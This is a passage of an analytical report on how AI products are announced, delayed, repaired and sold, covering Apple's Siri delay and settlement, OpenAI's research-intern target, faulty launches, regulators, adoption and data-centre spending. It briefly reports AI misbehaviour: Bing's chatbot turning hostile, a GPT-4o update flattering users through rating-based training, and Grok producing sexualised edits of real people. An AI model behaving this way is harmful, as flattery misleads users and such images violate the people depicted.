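Apple advertised the new Siri when it launched the iPhone 16 in September 2024. It postponed the features in March 2025 and then withdrew the ads, which had run for several months, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026). iDrop News' *When Will iOS 27's New Siri AI Features Arrive?* noted that journalists had never seen even a staged demonstration, and that insiders had described a barely functional prototype.

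Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, disputed part of this in interviews in June 2025. He said Apple had working software in 2024 but could not make the design reliable enough, so engineers moved to a new one. Apple also missed a reported target of shipping the features in early 2026, as Wccftech's *Apple Pays Quarter Of A Billion Dollars For Overpromising And Underdelivering* (2026) noted.

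On June 8, 2026, Apple (2026) announced "Siri AI" and promised a public beta later that year. Gizmodo reported that the beta came out on September 14 in English only, and Apple added more languages on October 26. At launch, Apple withheld it from iPhones and iPads in the EU and from all customers in China.

Apple released the new Siri 461 days late by its 2024 promise, a slippage of 1.26. The same release was early by its 2026 promise, because Apple had 206 days, until December 31, and used 98 of them, a slippage of −0.52.

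The new Siri still counts as a preview because of its beta label, although anyone with a supported device and language can use it. Early reviews suggest that it does what Apple promised. Christoffel (2026) reached that conclusion in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, after using a test version for a month. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) also found that it could answer complex questions, and noted that Apple had used Google's Gemini models to train it. A better test than reviewers' impressions would be to try the requests shown in the 2024 ads on the phones Apple was selling at the time and count how many succeed.

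### What the delay cost Apple

In March 2025, Peter Landsheft filed the first proposed class action accusing Apple of overhyping the iPhone's AI, and seven related cases followed, according to Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*. The buyers accused Apple of false advertising and unfair competition. Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million, without admitting liability.

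The settlement covers people in the United States who bought an iPhone 16 or iPhone 15 Pro between the June 2024 announcement and March 29, 2025. The *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) starts each claim at $25 per phone and caps it at $95. Five of the plaintiffs objected that some buyers had much stronger claims than others. The court disagreed, reasoning that the promised features were worth the same on every eligible phone. It will hold the final hearing in September 2027.

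The Next Web estimated that roughly 36 million owners are eligible. If every owner claimed for one phone, each would get less than $7. The fund can pay $25 on at most 10 million phones, or 28% of the total, and lawyers' fees will reduce that number.

The $250 million settlement is small for Apple. At the iPhone 16's starting price of $799, the company would take in that much revenue from about 313,000 phones, less than 1% of those covered, though earning it in profit would take more. Nobody has shown how many people bought a phone because of the Siri ads, but if the ads raised sales by even a few percent, they may have earned Apple more than the settlement cost.

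Shareholders led by South Korea's National Pension Service are also suing Apple, arguing that the delays cost investors billions. In February 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss the case. Apple called the claim that fraud had caused its share price to fall a "massive and unsupported leap" (AppleInsider, 2026).

### Amazon's slower promise

Amazon demonstrated a more conversational version of its Alexa assistant on stage in September 2023. It announced the finished product, Alexa+, in February 2025 and began giving customers early access at the end of March. The early version lacked some of the features Amazon had shown. Alexa+ became available to all US customers on February 4, 2026.

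Amazon made Alexa+ generally available 868 days after first demonstrating it, slightly longer than the 826 days Apple took. Alexa+ still has no slippage by this measure, because Amazon never gave a firm date for general availability, and any firm can avoid slippage in the same way.

Amazon's caution benefited customers. The company showed working software early, then gave more people access as it fixed problems. It also included Alexa+ in its Prime subscription, so few people had bought anything expensive because of what it had promised. By contrast, people who bought an iPhone in 2024 had paid hundreds of dollars before Apple announced the delay.

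### OpenAI's automated research intern

AI firms also set dates for what their models will be able to do. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that Altman said on October 28, 2025, that OpenAI was on track for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the date for the AI researcher as March 2028.

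OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026, that it had reached the intern goal. The announcement came 24 days before the end-of-month deadline, out of 337 days allowed, for a slippage of −0.07. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take an experienced researcher several days.

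The company supported this with records of how its researchers work. In January, the typical researcher made modest use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. By mid-August, the typical researcher's daily use was worth more than $600 at the prices OpenAI charges developers. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) sensibly noted that these figures show how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

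The agents' success rate is more informative. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarised new estimates that OpenAI published in November.

| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% in March, 46% in October |
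| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% in March, 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs | 79%, August to mid-October |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25%, August to mid-October |

Success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the models' own improvement could be larger or smaller. Asked a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents.

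OpenAI met its target as defined in September. An intern works under direction, so needing human help does not count against the claim. But the definition includes tasks lasting several days, while these estimates cover tasks of up to eight hours. The definition also has no minimum success rate, so a system that completes only one three-day task in ten would fit it.

Evidence from outside OpenAI is consistent with its own. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models for METR and concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. That difficulty will matter more for the March 2028 target. Harvey said the 2028 system could handle entire research projects autonomously, but OpenAI now describes a researcher that works "under human supervision", which is probably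 safer but is also an easier target to meet.

OpenAI may also choose to miss the date. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown the same weekend the company announced the intern. We cannot tell from a delay alone whether a firm failed or stopped because its safeguards were not ready.

### Executives' forecasts and experts' dates

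Executives' broader forecasts have more often set dates that were too early. In April 2024 Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025, and within two years at most. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026 or the following year. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this was true of many teams at Anthropic, but Google put its own share at about half.

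Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. According to OpenAI's records, agents did not work more hours than people in its research organisation until June 2026. If that counts as a material change, it suggests that Altman's prediction was right but about six months early.

Expert forecasters expect a slower pace. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed specialists and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

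These dates conflict with OpenAI's less than they seem to, because they refer to different milestones. The institute's definition requires a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. OpenAI could build an automated AI researcher in 2028 and still be decades from a system that does this in law, accounting and every other office job.

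The experts have also underestimated progress on questions with near dates. The survey asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' predictions. So far, the leaders have tended to expect progress too early and the panel too late, which is a good reason not to plan around either group's forecasts.

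### Fast launches that needed repair

Google's first public demonstration of Bard, in February 2023, included an advertisement in which the chatbot credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, although another telescope had taken one in 2004. Journalists noticed within two days, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google could have found the error with a search. Bard's tendency to invent facts was harder to fix than the advertisement, and Google opened the chatbot to users six weeks later with a warning that it might be wrong.

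The other launches in this group put faulty products in front of users or were about to.

| Product | Launch | Main repair | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot | February 7, 2023, in preview | Limit of five questions per conversation, February 17 | 10 days |
| Google's AI Overviews | May 14, 2024, across the US | Limits on satire and forum posts, announced May 30 | 16 days |
| Microsoft's Recall | Announced May 20, 2024, for June 18 | Redesign announced June 7; wide release April 25, 2025 | 18 days to the redesign, 340 to release |
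| GPT-4o update | April 24–25, 2025 | Return to the earlier version, begun April 28 | About 5 days |
| Grok's image editing on X | Late December 2025 | Block on undressing real people, January 14, 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks |

In long conversations, Bing's chatbot became hostile or declared its love for users. Microsoft explained that many questions in a row could confuse the model about which one it was answering, and that the model tended to copy a user's tone. The company had not expected people to chat with a search engine for hours. But it had some warning, because a user in India had complained on a Microsoft forum in November 2022 that an earlier test version gave rude replies.

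AI Overviews puts an AI-written summary above Google's search results. Google tested it with volunteers for a year before launching it to everyone in the US. Within days, it was advising people to put glue on pizza and eat a small rock every day. The rock advice came from a satirical article, which the system used because few serious web pages cover the subject. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that the company had tested extensively, but that millions of people enter searches no tester has thought of. That would be a fair defence of errors in a small trial, but Google had already run one before it expanded the feature from volunteers to the whole country.

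Recall takes regular pictures of a computer's screen so that the user can search them later. Security researchers who examined an early version found that it stored the text from those pictures without adequate encryption, so malicious software could steal a record of almost everything a person had done on the computer. Seventeen days before Microsoft announced Recall, Nadella had told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Microsoft made the feature optional, encrypted the data and postponed the release. It had planned to release Recall 29 days after announcing it and was 311 days late, a slippage of 10.7 times the planned period. The ratio is that high mostly because the original schedule was short, and the delay protected users.

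OpenAI's GPT-4o update is the best documented of these failures. The update made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced the problem to several changes that had each looked useful. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor agreement. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

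OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process, so it had to weigh those impressions against the good scores, and it decided to rely on the scores. The user trial was unlikely to catch the fault because users rate flattering models highly, and adding more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

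OpenAI noticed the problem over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It then promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the measurements look good.

xAI's Grok made it easy for users of Musk's social network X to alter other people's photographs, and many used it to digitally undress women and, in some cases, children. xAI limited image generation on X to paying customers on January 9, 2026, and blocked such edits for everyone five days later. Reuters reporters could still obtain some sexualised images in later tests. The risk was easy to foresee, since an earlier xAI tool had produced nude videos of the singer Taylor Swift for a journalist in August 2025.

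A short repair time usually means that the firm had a simple way to undo or limit the problem. OpenAI could return to the old GPT-4o, and Microsoft could cap the length of a conversation. Recall took almost a year because Microsoft had to rebuild its storage. A fault can still do a lot of harm when the repair is quick. One that lasts five days in a product with 100 million daily users affects more user-days than one that lasts a year in a product with a million.

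### Fast launches that held up

OpenAI staff learned in mid-November 2022 that they were to release a chatbot quickly, and ChatGPT came out about two weeks later. The company called it a research preview and had promised the public nothing in advance, so the launch missed no public deadline. ChatGPT invented facts from the start, as OpenAI warned on the day of release. Four years later it is still available and does far more than the original announcement described.

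Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes software, as a limited preview in February 2025, made it generally available 87 days later, and still sells it. Google announced its research assistant NotebookLM in May 2023, opened it to a small group that July and to US adults in December, and removed the experimental label in October 2024. NotebookLM took longer, but its first users had a working product within two months of the announcement.

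Mistakes mattered less in ChatGPT, Claude Code and NotebookLM. ChatGPT's first users were trying out a novelty, programmers can test Claude Code's work, and NotebookLM answers from documents that its users supply. Google showed AI Overviews to people who wanted a reliable answer and had not chosen to try an experiment. These examples show that speed alone cannot explain the failures. They are too few to give a success rate, especially since people remember failures like the suggestion to put glue on pizza better than they remember uneventful launches.

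### Announcing early to hold off rivals

"Vaporware" is a product that a firm announces long before it can deliver it, if it ever does. An early announcement can take sales from a rival because some customers will wait for the new product. Farrell and Saloner showed in *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) that this can lead a whole market to adopt the announced product, even when customers as a group would have been better off with the existing one.

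Customers use a promised launch date to decide whether to wait for a product, so a wrong date can leave them worse off. Suppose a customer plans to replace their next device 24 months from now, and can either buy a rival's product today or wait for one that is 25% better. If the wait is four months, the customer gets 20 months of the better product, which is worth 25 months of the rival's. Waiting is worthwhile up to 4.8 months. If the firm promises four months but takes twelve, the customer who waits gets the equivalent of only 15 months of the rival's product. Had the firm given an accurate date, the customer would have bought the rival's product and had all 24 months.

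There is some evidence that firms announce products early to hinder rivals, and that it works. In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Bayus, Jain and Rao studied software announcements and concluded that some firms made them early to discourage competitors from entering a market. Dranove and Gandal (2003) found that the announcement of DIVX, a rival video-disc format, temporarily slowed the adoption of DVD players.

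The tactic should work less well for chatbots, because customers have little reason to wait when they can pay for a rival's chatbot now and cancel once the better one arrives. It should work better for phones and long business contracts, where switching is harder. Apple's 2024 announcement fits that pattern, since a buyer who expected a smarter Siri had a reason not to switch to an Android phone. But this does not establish Apple's motive, because a firm that sincerely expected to finish in a year would have made the same announcement.

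### US enforcement against false AI claims

American regulators have mostly pursued small firms over claims about products already on sale. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced five cases in September 2024 under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC said the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, although independent testing had put its accuracy on general text at 53%.

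The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors from the same kind of claim. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company that had said its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, although most orders still needed human help. Three months later the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app. They alleged the founder had raised more than $42 million by describing purchases as automated when overseas workers were completing them by hand.

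In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order in one of the five original cases, against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. That case concerned what customers might do with the tool, not whether Rytr had exaggerated what the tool could do, so the cancellation leaves the rule against false claims intact.

That rule requires an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Regulators can apply it fairly easily to "98% accurate" by asking to see the test, but "coming next year" is harder to judge because a reasonable promise can still turn out to be wrong. US securities law also protects many forecasts that come with adequate warnings, which makes it harder for investors to challenge them. This helps explain why a large firm with good lawyers runs less legal risk from an optimistic launch date than a small firm does from an invented accuracy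 score.

### Honest delays and misleading promises

A long-standing FTC rule on goods ordered by mail, telephone or internet offers a useful standard for judging delays, although it was not written for software features. A seller needs a reasonable basis for the shipping date it advertises. If it cannot meet that date, it must tell the customer and offer a chance to cancel for a refund. Whether a delay is honest therefore depends on what the firm knew when it set the date, how soon it admitted the problem and whether it let customers cancel.

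Microsoft does fairly well on Recall because it had a working version and announced the postponement five days before the new computers went on sale, so anyone who wanted one mainly for Recall could still decide not to buy it. Its mistake was announcing a date before dealing with an obvious security problem.

Apple's record is more mixed. If Federighi's account is right, the company had some basis for its June 2024 promise, and replacing an unreliable design was better than shipping it. The September ads are harder to defend, because Apple was using the features to sell phones on which they did not work, and it did not tell buyers about the delay until March. Under the settlement, a buyer who chose an iPhone for the new Siri will probably receive a small fraction of the phone's price, more than two years after buying it.

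Dated targets for AI's abilities need one more safeguard, because a firm can change the goal as well as the date. To avoid being suspected of changing its March 2028 goal, OpenAI could publish now which research projects the system must complete, how often it must succeed and how much human help it may receive.

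## Use, productivity and money: whether fast deployment pays

Microsoft began selling its Copilot assistant for office work to large businesses in November 2023. By July 2026 it had sold more than 30 million single-user licences, about one for every fifteen people who use Microsoft's office software at work. Microsoft can offer a new feature to all of those people at once, but it took almost three years to persuade employers to pay for this many licences.

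### From being offered AI to gaining from it

Technology firms often fail to distinguish between four measures of success: how many people they offer an AI feature to, how many use it, how many pay for it, and how much customers gain from it. Microsoft has published a figure for each.

| Measure | Microsoft's figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People offered the product | Over 450 million business seats for its office software, January 2026 | Includes people who never try it |
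| Active users | 900 million a month for AI features in all products, and 150 million for the Copilot products, October 2025 | One brief use a month is enough to count |
| Paying users | Over 30 million Copilot seats, July 2026 | An employer may buy seats that nobody uses |
| Value gained | 43 minutes saved per employee per day in one trial | Depends on how the trial measured time |

Microsoft had 30 million paid Copilot seats in July 2026, which is 6.7% of 450 million office seats. In January it had 15 million, or 3.3%, so the share doubled in six months. The true July share is probably slightly lower because the number of office seats was also growing, by about 6% a year. If half of that growth came after January, the share is 6.5%. The seat figures come from Microsoft's calls with investors in October 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

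*Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) points out that the paid count excludes consumer subscriptions and office workers who use Copilot Chat without a paid Copilot licence. Microsoft did not update the count in October 2026. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the company instead told investors that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. That growth is encouraging, but without a starting number nobody outside Microsoft can tell how many daily users there are.

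A feature inside an existing product gains users much faster than a product people have to buy. Microsoft's AI features had 900 million monthly users, 30 times the number of paid Copilot seats counted nine months later. Google benefits from the same kind of placement, which has also brought legal challenges. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, described AI Overviews and AI Mode as part of "one seamless search experience". People who search may see an AI summary without asking for one, so counting them mostly measures the popularity of Google Search.

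People usually choose to open Google's Gemini app, which makes its user count more meaningful. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the app passed one billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier. Google gave no figures for the app's paying subscribers, revenue or daily use. On the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported 8 million paid seats of Gemini Enterprise, a product for businesses, when the app had 750 million monthly users. The two products have different customers, so the ratio of seats to users, about 1%, is not the share of app users who pay.

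Customers' gains are the hardest of the four to measure. Microsoft told investors that staff at NHS England, part of the English health service, saved an average of 43 minutes a day in a trial of Copilot. That would be almost a tenth of a 7.5-hour day, but Microsoft did not explain how the savings were measured. NHS England's decision to give Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff is stronger evidence because it had already tried the product.

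### How far use trails release

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. The share had reached a quarter by December 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Businesses therefore adopted AI slightly faster than they had expected, but three quarters of them still did not use it four years after ChatGPT came out.

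Longer comparisons are unreliable because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write job advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

Estimates of AI use also depend on what a survey counts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts the share of firms using AI around the end of 2025 at 18%, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cited a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work. Some of them presumably used it before their employers had adopted any AI.

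Evidence that AI makes workers more productive is still scarce, as *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) noted in December. Productivity gains may not show up in company profits. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs and competition forces prices down, customers benefit and profits stay the same. But a company that sees no effect on its profits has less reason to pay more for AI next year.

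Slow adoption weakens the case for rushing a launch. A business that takes a year to choose an AI supplier is unlikely to care whether a product came out two weeks earlier, unless it makes its choice in those two weeks.

### Why more code does not bring as many more products

AI has been most useful in programming, so gains should show up there first. Microsoft says that by July 2026, one in three pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on GitHub, its code-sharing platform, involved an AI agent.

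However, the number of pull requests is weak evidence of productivity. Suppose a firm orders its developers to double their output with AI, and they make twice as many pull requests without raising the share that the firm later reverses. Some developers may have split one change into two smaller ones. The firm also has twice as many reversals to deal with. Firms mostly reverse changes that break something, so the share reversed doesn't reflect how much of the code works but will be hard to maintain.

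Even a real increase in code brings a smaller increase in finished products, because writing code is only part of making software. Suppose a release takes 100 hours: 36 for writing code and 64 for deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. If AI makes writing the code three times as fast, that part takes 12 hours and the release takes 76, so the team can make 32% more releases in the same time. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team could make only 56% more.

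These hours are invented. Developers may also use AI to try more ideas and discard most of them, or to put more code into each release, and then the number of releases would rise even less. An AI firm that launches a better coding model a few weeks sooner speeds up one stage of its customers' work, but the customers still have to speed up the other stages.

The gains in the wider economy are narrow. *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that output per worker is rising fast in a few AI-heavy US industries while their payrolls shrink. Output per worker can rise even when total output doesn't. If an industry cuts its staff by 10% and produces the same amount, its output per worker rises by 11% and its employers save money.

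### How long a lead lasts

Executives who hurry a launch often expect an early lead to last. As a check on this, the table uses Epoch AI's release dates and scores to show which models held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from August 2025 until April 23, 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro took the top spot.

| Model | Firm | Took the lead | Days on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 7, 2025 | 103 |
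| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 18, 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | February 5, 2026 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | February 19, 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 5, 2026 | 49 |

A model held the lead for 43 days on average. OpenAI led for 222 of the 259 days, but needed four models to do it. Some of the leads are too small to be sure of. GPT-5.3 Codex beat Claude Opus 4.6, released the same day, by 0.6 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Leads were still short in November 2026, when Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set about a week earlier.

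Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Launching a week early extends a firm's lead over these free competitors by only about 6%.

Many customers do not buy the best model. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) examined OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many firms' models. Models scoring more than 10% below the best one available that week handled about 84% of the text that went through OpenRouter's most popular models. In one week of August 2026, six models carried about 80% of the volume, at an average of one-fortieth of the price of Claude Fable 5. Tunguz, an investor, acknowledges that these data leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and who probably use the best models more often. But Tunguz also cites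 data from the finance company Ramp, in which Fable 5 made up only 11% of spending on Anthropic a month after its launch.

Customers also switch between AI assistants. Rijo reported figures from the research company Comscore showing that ChatGPT's share of US prompts to seven assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not publish its sample size or margin of error, but a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Microsoft has made switching easier for businesses with an automatic mode that chooses an AI model for each request. Millward reported that 90% of queries to Copilot's office assistant used this mode, so work can move to or from a new model without the customer signing a new contract.

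Tunguz expects large companies to behave differently, settling on one or two suppliers and keeping a model once it does a valuable job well. If so, suppliers benefit from having a product ready before those companies choose. That could justify hurrying to meet a particular customer's deadline, but it is a poor reason to hurry every launch.

Google is the best-known late entrant, and it has recovered. Its cloud business, which rents out computing and sells AI models to companies, had revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 103% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The cloud business's operating profit rose from about 24% of revenue to 36%. Search revenue, which Google had feared losing to chatbots, grew by 12%.

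OpenAI still gained a lot from being first, since ChatGPT had half of those US prompts more than three years after its launch. But ChatGPT introduced most people to a new kind of product. Most launches since 2023 have been more like releasing a slightly better model two weeks before a rival does, which brings no comparable advantage.

### Spending against revenue

*Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together expect to spend more than $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, mostly for data centres. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, equal to 49% of its revenue. It can afford this for now, because it made a quarterly profit of $36.6 billion and forecast that its operations would bring in more cash than it invests. Meta has less room to spend, having said that its cash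 position had turned negative. It also raised its 2026 spending plan to as much as $145 billion, and its shares fell.

This spending is hard to compare with AI revenue because the firms combine AI sales with ordinary storage, databases and advertising. Google's quarterly cloud revenue of $30.7 billion would come to about $123 billion a year, less than the $175 billion to $185 billion that Alphabet planned at the start of 2026 to invest that year. This comparison makes the investment look worse because it leaves out Search, which also uses the new data centres, but better because it leaves out the electricity and staff that cloud revenue must also cover.

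Equipment also wears out or becomes outdated. About two thirds of Microsoft's capital spending goes on chips and other short-lived assets. At that share, the short-lived assets in a $175 billion annual budget would lose about $23 billion of value a year, or $64 million a day, if they last five years. If they last only three, the loss is about $107 million a day. A firm therefore needs customers soon after it installs the machines, and cannot wait a decade as it might with a building.

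Many of the commitments run for years. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of them, some running past 2031. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $389.9 billion on computing from several suppliers. Under one of those contracts, it owes Microsoft $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, or roughly $7 billion a year, however little computing it uses.

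Cloud companies also get back some of the money they invest in AI developers, which pay them for computing. The cloud companies record both these sales and any rise in the value of their stakes in the developers. Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. In January, about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future business sales came from OpenAI, another company it has funded. If demand for these developers' models fell short of expectations, the cloud companies could lose sales and investment value at the same time. Microsoft replies that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers that do not build frontier models, which makes its present income safer than its contracted future sales.

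Borrowing by AI firms exposes their lenders to the risk that profits disappoint. The Bank of England has warned that, as these firms borrow more, a fall in their share prices could also cause losses on loans and threaten the wider financial system. The Bank did not predict that profits will disappoint.

### Power, chips and people

Even a firm with unlimited money could not build data centres as fast as it wanted. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 415 in 2024. That increase equals roughly 60 gigawatts of continuous power. For comparison, Microsoft added one gigawatt of capacity in the second quarter of 2026.

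The agency also warned that strained grids could delay about a fifth of planned data-centre projects. Equipment has become more expensive as well. Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that higher component prices had added to its capital spending. Data centres also need construction workers, and Lichtenberg reported that Goldman Sachs estimates they have already raised US construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend.

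These shortages limit how many people can use a model more than they delay its launch, because a firm short of computing capacity can still release a model on schedule and restrict who gets it. In January 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that the company had to divide scarce capacity among cloud customers, its own Copilots and its researchers. Google removed two of the three Gemini models from free accounts in October, though it did not give a reason.

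There is much less evidence on whether staff can keep up. People who use AI at work put in 90 minutes more a day than those who do not, according to a report by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak that Wilkins cited. AI may explain little of the difference, since busy people have more reason to try a tool that might save time. The comparison also describes workplaces that use AI, so it cannot show whether engineers and safety testers at AI firms are overworked.

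Public evidence of turnover at those firms is mostly individual departures, such as researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's from OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns. Microsoft's staff fell by 2% in the year to June 2026, and in October it offered buyouts to about 60,000 more people, 27% of its workforce. Cuts that large could slow reviews if experienced reviewers leave, but they could also fall mainly on sales and older products. The number of safety reviewers per launch, and how long they stay, would be far more informative than total headcount.

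### Building early and releasing early

Firms have good reason to build data centres before customers order the capacity. A data centre takes much longer to build than an AI model takes to release, so a firm that waits for proof of demand will be unable to meet it. Microsoft said in January 2026 that demand exceeded its supply, and its Azure cloud business was growing by 48% a year by the third quarter. Google's higher cloud profits suggest that its early spending has begun to earn a return too.

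A firm can build data centres early without releasing models early, because the data centres can run any model. Microsoft rents computing to OpenAI and Anthropic as well as using it for its own products. If it delays one of its own models by a month to finish testing, customers can use the same machines to run older models or a rival's. The $64 million a day in lost equipment value is therefore a poor estimate of what a delay costs a firm whose data centres are full, though it is a better one for a firm whose new machines stand idle until its next model attracts customers.

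OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed than Microsoft because they depend on their own models for nearly all their income. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) argued that both face pressure to keep producing better models to justify their valuations, and that they must also stop customers from moving to cheaper open models. Mills cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that firms will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. On this view, large fixed costs lead a firm to accept a greater risk of failure in order to get revenue sooner.

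The argument is plausible, but it relies on incentives and insiders' opinions, and Mills does not identify a launch that a firm brought forward to satisfy investors. Investors can also lose money when a hurried product fails, as Google's did after Bard's faulty demonstration. Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model, so market pressure does not always prevent delays.

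Alongside dated testing records for each release, a few more figures from the firms would settle much of this disagreement:

- the share of new computing capacity in use, and how much of it runs models more than six months old;
- revenue from AI, leaving out sales to developers in which the firm owns shares;
- the share of paid seats that customers still use and renew after a year;
- the planned and actual date of each launch, with the dates of earnings reports, share sales and bond issues.

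Full data centres, high renewal rates and testing periods that stay the same length would support the case for spending ahead of demand. If a need for money were forcing premature releases, firms short of cash would be the most likely to bring launches forward to just before an earnings report or bond sale, test less and have more faults afterwards. Researchers would have to compare firms with models of similar ability, because having weaker models could both leave a firm short of cash and make it hurry.

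## Competition cases: rapid deployment by firms that already dominate

On October 31, 2024, Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to the home version of its office software in Australia and raised the price. Subscribers on automatic renewal got both changes unless they acted. A start-up with an equally good assistant would have had to find each of those subscribers and persuade them to sign up. The main competition cases about AI assistants concern how established firms use the advantage of having existing customers.

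### How existing customers become AI users

The simplest method is default placement, which means adding an assistant to a product people already use. If 500 million people use an app and 4% of them press a new AI button in its first week, the assistant has 20 million users. A start-up that spends $3 on advertising for each new user would pay $60 million to match that.

Firms also buy default placement from other companies. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Google Asia Pacific Pte Ltd* (2025) concerned Google's understandings with the phone companies Telstra and Optus to continue revenue-sharing agreements covering search on Android phones. Those understandings ended in March 2021, more than four years before the judgment.

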